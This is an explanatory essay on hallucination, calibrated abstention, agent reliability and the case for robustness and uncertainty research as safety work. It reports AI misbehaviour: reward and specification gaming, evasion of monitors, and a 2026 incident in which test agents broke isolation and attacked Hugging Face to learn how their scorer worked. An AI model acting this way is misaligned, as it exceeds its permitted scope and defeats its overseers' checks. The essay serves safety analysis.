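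### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Methods that only compare a model's answers with one another cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. For example, a model may have learned the wrong date for a treaty from a widely copied web page. If all ten sampled answers give that date, they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. A thousand samples would give the same result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

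Detecting a false answer that a model repeats across samples requires information from outside those samples. The system could check the answer against a reliable source. A probe could also help if it was trained on similar errors labeled as false. A second language model is less dependable because it may have learned the same error from the same web page.

With labelled questions, a developer can at least limit how often such errors reach users. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any uncertainty score. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the n calibration answers that pass it, finds the share that are wrong, and adds a margin for chance:

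upper bound = share wrong + √( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

Here K is the number of thresholds considered and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The developer then picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound below the target. Suppose K is 20 and δ is 5%. If 300 answers pass and 5% are wrong, the bound is 15%. With 3,000 passing answers and the same error rate, the bound is 8.2%, which meets a 10% target.

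Consistent falsehoods in the calibration set count as errors, so the bound includes them. If they are too common even among the most confident answers, no threshold meets the target and the procedure reports failure. As in conformal prediction, the guarantee requires future questions to resemble the calibration questions.

### Why models guess

*Hallucinations* are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large collection of text, and that later training and grading reward guessing.

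Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be predicted from other people's. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often a birthday missing from the text will come up. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier form of this argument. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the training text.

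Kalai and colleagues extend the result to other errors by comparing writing with judging. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain cut-off. When the possible errors far outnumber the valid statements and the model is calibrated, the paper proves that, approximately,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying

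The classifier's test contains equal numbers of valid and false statements. When facts follow no pattern, the classifier can do little better than guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and almost everything the language model writes about those facts may be false.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid hallucinations but would predict the training text badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

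Most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and silence earns none. The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) and silence scores zero, a model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

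The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is above the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The expected score is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points at 60% confidence, so the model should abstain in the second case.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it. They also tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. The table shows results on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with no stated penalty. The shares of wrong and missing answers were calculated from two published scores, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point or two.

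| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions included a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the check improved all four models' scores.

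### Objections to the grading argument

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard. It does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores, because the researchers did not train any models with the new scoring method. Developers can already penalise wrong answers in training, regardless of what public benchmarks reward.

Strict penalties can also favour useless models. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that never answered would have ranked above them. The negative scores correctly show the models' overconfidence, but such a ranking would not help anyone choose a model.

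Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model would have to infer from the conversation whether someone wants a guess for a pub quiz or a drug dose for a patient. Marking every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also ignores hedged answers. A reply such as "Probably 1998, but check" is more informative than an abstention and less misleading than "1998" alone.

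The birthday argument also has limits. Models have often invented academic references, even though most publications appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor storage of such facts causes these errors, since a simple database of titles would do better.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A stated penalty helps only if models respond to it. The four commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at the higher penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the same rule on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt included an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being right was below t. In half of the tests, the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which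 the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a far larger effect on abstention than the threshold, which had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even reduced abstention slightly. On 40% of the questions, one model reversed itself in ways that no fixed estimate of its own accuracy could justify, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Other changes of wording also had large effects. A request for brevity lowered abstention to 9% at t = 0.75, and permission to abstain, with no threshold given, raised it to 55%.

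Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was right, so the model didn't have to estimate it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.037. Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but on real questions, where they had to judge their own answers, their abstention rose by only about 3 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

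Wording mostly determined how often these models abstained, but uncertainty somewhat influenced which questions they declined. With the added line and t = 0.75, they answered only 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right. When they had to answer every question, their accuracy ranged from 35% to 61%.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mixture. The researchers gave three models obscure factual questions and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess, to check whether it would have been right. GPT-5 mini had abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right.

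Zong and colleagues also tried prompts that combined a request for stated confidence, a set of principles about honesty, and payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, so it must have answered many below the threshold. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%. For Gemini and Llama, the combined prompt did better than this ranking by confidence.

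A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, which ensures it is applied consistently. Moon corrected P(True) with labelled questions and showed an answer only if the corrected value was above t. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the system answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. But the method is still vulnerable to distribution shift. When the labelled questions came from one trivia set and the test questions from a more obscure one, the system answered too many questions and, at t = 0.75, scored worse than it would have by answering none.

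### Training for calibrated confidence and abstention

Reinforcement learning can put the penalty for wrong answers into the reward. For a threshold τ, a developer can pay 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only above τ. A model that states a confidence s would answer at every threshold below s. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

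zs − s²/2 = ½ [ z − (s − z)² ]

Apart from the factor of one half, this reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score. Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, p. The expected reward is then p²/2, so greater accuracy also increases it. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with the reward in brackets and reported much better calibration than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, with almost no loss of accuracy.

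Training the decision to abstain has given weaker results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of the threshold reward, three times each, and found no consistent gains among them. Each run used only 504 questions, so training on more might have worked. They got better results with a separate *selector*. To build it, they sampled 8,000 of the original model's answers, labelled them right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to tell right answers from wrong ones.

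The selector was compared with corrected P(True) from the original model on the same trivia answers, at two thresholds. The selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it beat corrected P(True) but scored worse than never answering.

Moon trained a small model to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at lower thresholds, but it answered 31% at 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds fixed the order, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But the training had tied abstention to one form of prompt, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer 93% or more at 0.75.

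Moon's attempt to train the same model's stated confidence also went wrong. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29% for nearly every answer. They were less overconfident, but their stated confidence could not be used to tell which answers to trust. The same training worked better on a Qwen model.

### Confident errors in current models

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right. Second-hand figures from the website Live in the Future put the rate at 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced all three.

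GPT-5.5's 86% rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. Live in the Future gives the model's accuracy as 57%, so it answered 86% of the remaining 43% wrongly. That is 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. The website reports a ratio of 1.51 because it divides 86 by 57, treating both percentages as shares of all questions. Even the corrected figure does not describe everyday use, because users ask easier questions and many systems can search the web.

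Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also affects calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before this stage and much less so after it. In all four of the small open model families that Moon tested, training on human or automated preferences between answers widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average, and left accuracy almost unchanged. With temperature scaling, the calibration error was about the same before and after preference training. This suggests that preference training mainly inflated the models' confidence and did little damage to their ranking of right and wrong answers.

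### Agents

An agent needs far higher reliability at each step than a system that answers single questions. If an agent is right at each step with probability 99%, and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only 61% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires 99.9% reliability per step. A confidence threshold of 75%, which may suit a single factual question, would be far too low for an agent, because ten steps that each just passed it would all be right only 6% of the time.

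Real errors are not independent. An agent may notice a failed command and try again, in which case the calculation is too pessimistic, or it may build on its mistakes. Muru Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 often followed a wrong answer with a false explanation, although it could identify 87% of these mistakes when asked about them separately.

High confidence in the latest step can also hide an earlier error. Suppose an agent reads an invoice for £4,100 as £1,400 and then calculates the tax. Its confidence in the calculation may be justified, but the payment will still be wrong. The developer needs an estimate for the whole chain of steps. Li and colleagues counted disagreements between two models and found that answers were less accurate when the reasoning before them contained more disagreements. This count could serve as the estimate, but they tested it only on mathematics,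 where nothing the model writes changes the next problem.

Estimating uncertainty by comparing repeated samples is harder for agents than for question answering. Ten complete runs take ten times the compute, two different sequences of actions may both be right, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated just to compare results. An agent can instead propose several next actions and ask for help if they conflict. But if it has already misread an invoice, for example, every proposal would start from the same mistake, and all of them could include the same wrong payment.

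## The case for treating both as core safety problems, and the objections

A payment of the wrong amount harms one company, which can often get the money back. But several research agendas treat unreliable behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs as one of the central problems of AI safety, alongside deliberate misuse and loss of control.

### Three research agendas

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check the system against it often. The objective may be right, but the system may act on wrong conclusions because its training data were too limited or too narrow. Distribution shift belongs to this last group. For example, an agent running a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of power, and overload the grid. They also note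 that safety checks can fail silently when they rely on trained models, such as a vision system used to check whether a route is clear.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the field into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (detecting hazards), alignment (the model's aims) and external safety (how people and organisations handle the model). They put resistance to attacks under robustness. They put calibration under monitoring because a person overseeing a model has to know when to trust it and when to override it.

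Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connect these areas through an equation from general risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Risk is only notionally the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. At a chemical plant, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, a remote site reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. With an AI system, alignment reduces the hazard from the system itself, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Adversarial training improves robustness and calibration helps with monitoring, so they act on different factors, and a developer who has one can still gain from the other.

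*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It proposes two lines of defence against systems with harmful aims. Developers first try to train a model that behaves well. This includes *robust training*, in which they look for inputs that cause failures, partly by automated adversarial training, and add them to the training data. If that fails, monitoring and access controls limit the damage. Uncertainty estimation supports both lines by helping to select which inputs to add and which cases to pass from a monitor that uses little compute to a more capable one that uses more.

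Governments have taken up parts of this work. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda includes testing the safeguards companies put on their models, alongside work on control and alignment. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

### How experts rank the work

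*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. For importance, respondents said how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings by the product of their two average scores.

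| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 42 | Adversarial training on outputs, for alignment | 3.80 | 3.60 | 5 |
| 51 | Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

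These ranks are fragile. If one of the four people who rated the importance of uncertainty quantification had scored it one point higher, it would have tied for 28th place. So few people rated adversarial robustness in vision systems that it has no rank. The respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much less widely used.

The survey still counts somewhat against calling either method a top priority, but it doesn't show that the experts thought them unimportant, since every average in the table is at or above the neutral 3. The ranking also treats each area separately, although some depend on others. For example, monitoring of agents came fourth, and Shah and colleagues think monitoring benefits greatly from models that track their own uncertainty, and may require them.

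### The argument

None of the agendas sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Deployed systems will meet inputs that their training did not cover.
2. Some failures are intolerable even once.
3. Greater capability does not remove the problem.
4. Other safety methods rely on learned models that can themselves be exploited.
5. Research on today's systems will carry over to later ones.

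A reader could accept the premises that unfamiliar inputs are inevitable and that some failures are intolerable, and still expect improvements in models to solve the problem without dedicated safety research. Someone who accepts every premise except that today's research will carry over to later systems would agree that the problem is important but see no reason to work on it yet.

### Inputs that training did not cover

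The failures in earlier sections, from sepsis alerts in a pandemic to robotaxis in a blackout, support this premise. Hendrycks and colleagues add the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, creating a feedback loop that wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Systems that act on the world can therefore help create the strange inputs on which they fail. A milder form of this occurs in language models. Some have generated text identifying themselves as a different company's model. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the many transcripts from that other model on the internet.

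One objection is that developers can fix each gap once it appears. Shah and colleagues recommend roughly this approach for most risks. They say developers should release a system in stages, watch for problems and then add more precise safeguards. This takes less work than guarding in advance against dangers that may never arise, and it works when the first few failures do limited harm. It also works better for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker who loses one weakness can look for another.

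The case for doing more in advance therefore rests on failures that are too serious to learn from afterwards.

### Failures that are intolerable even once

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has

−log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.99% is four. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that many systems have some sufficient level of reliability, beyond which the remaining risk is acceptable. They think that no such level exists for a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Each extra nine makes the catastrophe ten times less likely, so improvements stay valuable however reliable the system already is.

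Shah and colleagues accept that some harms are too severe to address only after they occur, but doubt that honest errors will cause them. They divide the risks into four overlapping groups. In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm. In *misalignment*, the system causes harm that it knows its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system does not know that its actions will be harmful. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm.

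Their agenda covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on the mistakes of AI systems as on human mistakes, where these practices have made severe harm extremely unlikely. Developers can make the systems more capable and keep them away from decisions with extreme stakes, such as the use of nuclear weapons. They can pass every action through a *shield*, a separate system that checks it first, as engineers did with an AI system that cooled data centres. They can also release systems in stages, starting where the stakes are low.

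Part of this disagreement is about the word "severe". Shah and colleagues use it to mean harm to humanity as a whole, and they say a fatal crash of a self-driving car would not count, because fatal crashes happen regularly without AI. A hospital can accept this definition and still need its sepsis alerts to be more robust and better calibrated.

The record of human mistakes is also an imperfect guide to how much harm AI mistakes will cause, because a thousand doctors have different training and make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. In that case, safety procedures that rely on a colleague noticing the error work less well. This does not show that AI mistakes will cause severe harm.

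Shah and colleagues name two exceptions. A system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and military competition might push countries to deploy systems despite extreme stakes. Their proposal for staged release also assumes that developers have already made the system highly robust, using the same methods the paper describes for misalignment. Leaving mistakes out of scope therefore changes their reason for robust training more than the training itself.

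The boundary between a mistake and misalignment is also less clear than it may seem. Shah and colleagues count a system as "knowing" anything in its internal workings or its training process, even if the system cannot put it into words. A system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A loan model that rejects more applicants from a minority group is misaligned, because part of the model lowers their scores. Under this definition, some failures that look like mistakes fall within their agenda.

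### Capability and reliability

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, considers the hope that adversarial examples are a symptom of incompetence. KataGo, for example, is superhuman at Go but struggles with positions that require careful counting. Perhaps such programs only imitate intelligence, and truly intelligent ones will not have these gaps. FAR AI's researchers find this plausible but are deeply uncertain. They note that greater capability often improves robustness, as when image classifiers start from a pretrained model. But they also note that people still lose their savings, and sometimes their lives, to cults, despite being generally intelligent and having evolved among others who tried to deceive them.

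The essay appeared in March 2023, so it can be tested against newer models. The results in earlier sections are mixed. Some simple jailbreaks have almost stopped working, but reworded requests and prompt injections still succeed against commercial models, and calibration has not improved steadily in either image or language models.

Greater size may help defended models more than undefended ones. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language-model classifiers in which adversarial training became more effective as the models grew, though attacks were still easy to find.

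FAR AI proposed a more precise test, which is to fit one scaling law to ordinary performance and another to robustness, then compare their slopes. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen as models grow. At the time, FAR AI knew of no quantitative scaling laws for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues have since fitted some, but only for small images. Nobody can safely apply their predictions to language models, where researchers do not agree on which attacks to allow.

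The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. If a new model fails a tenth as often on each task but people give it a hundred times as many tasks, the number of failures grows tenfold. More capable agents receive more authority, so each failure can do more damage. Amodei and colleagues expected this in 2016, when they contrasted systems that only make recommendations with systems that directly control machinery.

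The evidence supports a modest form of the premise. Greater capability removes many particular failures, but as of 2026 it has not produced a model that withstands determined attackers or reliably recognises its own errors. This could change with later systems.

### Safety methods that depend on vulnerable models

Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other AI systems to train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls these other systems, such as reward models and monitors, *helpers*. If the main system can exploit its helper, training may teach it to fool the helper rather than behave well.

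The danger depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and on its incentive to do so. FAR AI's researchers rated both for five approaches, using their own judgement:

| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge hard cases | Medium | High | High |
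| Imitation of recorded behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly combining copies of an imitation-trained model and training on their joint answers | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest when the helper's score is the training signal, because training then rewards every exploit it finds. This can happen even if the main system has no harmful intentions. Reward-model over-optimisation, described earlier, is an example, and FAR AI's researchers add that some reward models give high scores to gibberish. An auditing tool that runs once after training exerts much less pressure. But a company is unlikely to discard an expensive model after one failed audit. If it adjusts the training and repeats the audit until the model passes, it may be selecting a model whose faults the tool misses.

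Developers can respond to this by penalising the main system for moving too far from its starting point, and by collecting new human judgements as training goes on. New judgements help only if people notice the exploit in time. In one well-known case, training produced a robot that fooled the human judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

Shah and colleagues recommend keeping some checks out of training, so that a model that has learned to satisfy one check still faces others. They also see reason for optimism about monitors, because a misaligned model can keep repeating a harmful action only if the monitor misses it almost every time. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability one half, independently, the chance that ten attempts all go unnoticed is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. This helps much less if a single attempt is enough to cause the catastrophe, since the monitor would miss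 half of those attempts.

Robustness and uncertainty estimation support each other in monitoring. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its most capable monitor can examine 10,000 of them. A weaker monitor has to screen them all and choose the 1% to pass on. If its uncertainty estimates are accurate, it can pass on doubtful cases as well as obviously suspicious ones. But a harmful action that it rates as safe with high confidence will never reach the more capable monitor. Earlier experiments with image classifiers showed that attackers can create this kind of false confidence. Shah and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that detects it is being judged and adapts its behaviour. The weaker monitor therefore needs training against attacks on its confidence, as well as calibration on ordinary cases.

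FAR AI's researchers, by contrast, would rather develop *fault-tolerant* methods, which work even though the helpers remain exploitable. Training by imitation is a step toward this, because it gives the main system little incentive to search for the helper's errors. The researchers also think that an exploitable main system is not necessarily dangerous if its aims are good, especially if it can repair itself. One can therefore accept that vulnerable helpers are a core problem without thinking adversarial training is the best response.

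### Whether today's research will carry over

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons to start safety work early. First, about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, according to a report for the US Department of Defense that they cite. The internet, for example, began as an academic tool without much thought for security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for that. Second, people need time to find the faults in safety methods. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map passed peer review, and it took years for anyone to find the flaw.

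Critics can accept both reasons and still think researchers have been working on the wrong version of the problem. Researchers at FAR AI write in their essay that image classification is a poor proxy for transformative AI (systems powerful enough to reshape the world economy) and that small perturbations are a limited threat model. They also say the field has made only modest progress despite a great deal of attention.

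Hendrycks and Mazeika partly agree. They rated research problems by importance, neglect and how much progress extra work would bring. They gave adversarial robustness the top mark for importance but the lowest for neglect. Their category for uncertainty, which includes calibration, got a middle mark for importance and also the lowest for neglect. A problem can therefore be central to safety even if another researcher working on it would add relatively little. This may also explain why robustness to perturbations ranked 65th in the survey, which asked respondents what an extra $10 million would achieve.

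The record since then is mixed. Defences trained on small images did not carry over to language models, and neither did the limit ε. Adaptive attacks did carry over as a way to test defences, and SecPO's use of strong attacks in training derives from the min–max objective. Proper scoring rules and temperature scaling also moved to language models with few changes. Although adaptive attacks were already known, researchers often repeated the old mistake of testing new defences only against fixed attacks.

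In March 2023, FAR AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. They would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. These are personal estimates, not based on a model.

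Their hope for a late solution rests partly on cryptography. For decades, people broke ciphers about as fast as others invented them. Attackers broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, largely because its keys were short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study since. The comparison may be too hopeful, because cryptographers can choose mathematical functions that are hard to reverse, while developers of a classifier have to match a human concept, such as "horse" or "harmful request", that nobody can define exactly.

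### Safety research or capability research

Some critics think better robustness and calibration are simply better performance. A company that sells a medical model already wants it to work at new hospitals, so safety researchers would add little by working on the same problem. Shah and colleagues make a similar argument about mistakes. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and note that many people are already trying to make AI systems more capable.

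Hendrycks and Mazeika take seriously the problem that many safety metrics improve whenever models become more capable in general. They think general capability can both help and harm safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They therefore ask researchers to report both the change in the safety metric and the change in general performance. A method clearly counts as safety research if it improves the safety metric much more than general performance. In their example, more accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to detect unfamiliar inputs better, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy.

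Temperature scaling easily passes this test because it corrects a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Adversarial training also passes, because it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is a drawback. Larger pretrained models and more training data fail because they improve almost everything at once. The objection therefore applies to some ways of making models more reliable, but not to temperature scaling and adversarial training in their basic forms.

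Whether developers would do the work anyway depends largely on whether customers notice the failures. Customers notice an assistant that often makes mistakes, and a company that sells agents has a strong commercial reason to stop prompt injections. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will hardly affect sales until it causes a disaster. Public rankings can even discourage caution, as accuracy benchmarks for language models do.

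Methods that reduce performance face the opposite difficulty. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that competition will discourage companies from using a safety method that makes their products less capable, unless regulation requires it. Research that improves robustness with less loss of performance is therefore especially valuable. Adding training images, which raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, is an example, even though it looks like ordinary capability research.

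Better safety measures could also encourage companies to release dangerous systems earlier by giving them a false sense of security. Hendrycks and Mazeika think the field should guard against this, as other industries do. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors, its owner may stop reviewing its payments, and the remaining errors will then cost more.

### Wrong objectives

The second general objection is that neither method corrects a wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues classify distribution shift as a problem for systems that have the right objective but false beliefs. The cleaning robot that switches off its camera may have accurate beliefs about how this will affect its reward, so better calibration would not stop it and might even help it choose the most rewarding way to cheat.

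Adversarial training relies on a person or model to identify failures. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system whose reward depends on how many of its changes to a program a company accepts. It learns to aim for acceptance instead of good code, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. An adversary could search for tasks on which the system writes bad code, but if the reviewers judging the results can't recognise subtly bad code, training on those tasks will reward the same shortcuts.

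The objection is weaker for aims that a system has picked up by accident. Shah and colleagues distinguish *specification gaming*, in which the developer rewards the wrong thing, from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the training data fit several aims and the system learns an unintended one. The video-game agent that ran to the wall instead of the coin had misgeneralised in this way, and an adversary that moved the coin during training would have separated the aim of reaching the coin from that of reaching the wall. Robust training can therefore correct a wrong aim if the developer's judgement is sound and the adversary finds the situations in which the aims diverge.

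Both methods can also help protect a good but imperfect objective, such as a reward model, from exploitation, but they don't help if the people whose judgements were used to train it wanted the wrong thing.

### The Hugging Face breach

A breach in July 2026 involved several of these problems at once. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable source four days later, as it describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

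The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

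That motive suggests the problem lay in the agents' objective. If they broke into another company's systems to learn how to score well, more accurate beliefs about those systems would only have made them better at breaking in. Adversarial training could have helped in principle. Developers could build practice tests in which a break-in would reveal how the scorer works, treat every break-in as a failure, and train the agents against it. They would have to anticipate this incentive, or have an adversary that finds it. They would also have to make sure the agents didn't just learn to recognise the practice tests, as models with planted backdoors have done.

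Under DeepMind's division, the case also depends on what the agents knew. If they thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise, the attack was a mistake, and an agent that recognised its doubt about the limits of its task could have stopped to ask. If they knew it was out of bounds, the attack was misalignment. They would have had no doubt to report, and asking for permission would have hindered their aim. METR's finding about the motive fits misalignment better but does not settle the question, because an agent can be curious about a scorer and also confused about where the test ends.

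Uncertainty estimation would probably have been more useful in a separate monitor. Probing a server is normal in a hacking test, so a monitor cannot raise an alarm at every probe. It could hold a probe for human review when there was high uncertainty about who owned the server. That review would have had to happen before the attack, but OpenAI linked its agents to the breach a week after it ended.

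The message board case required simpler measures. If agents are supposed to be isolated, any message between them breaks the rule, and a monitor can report it without estimating uncertainty. The tools for keeping agents apart are the access controls and sandboxes in DeepMind's second line of defence. Adversarial training might make an agent less likely to use an open connection, but security engineers still have to close it.
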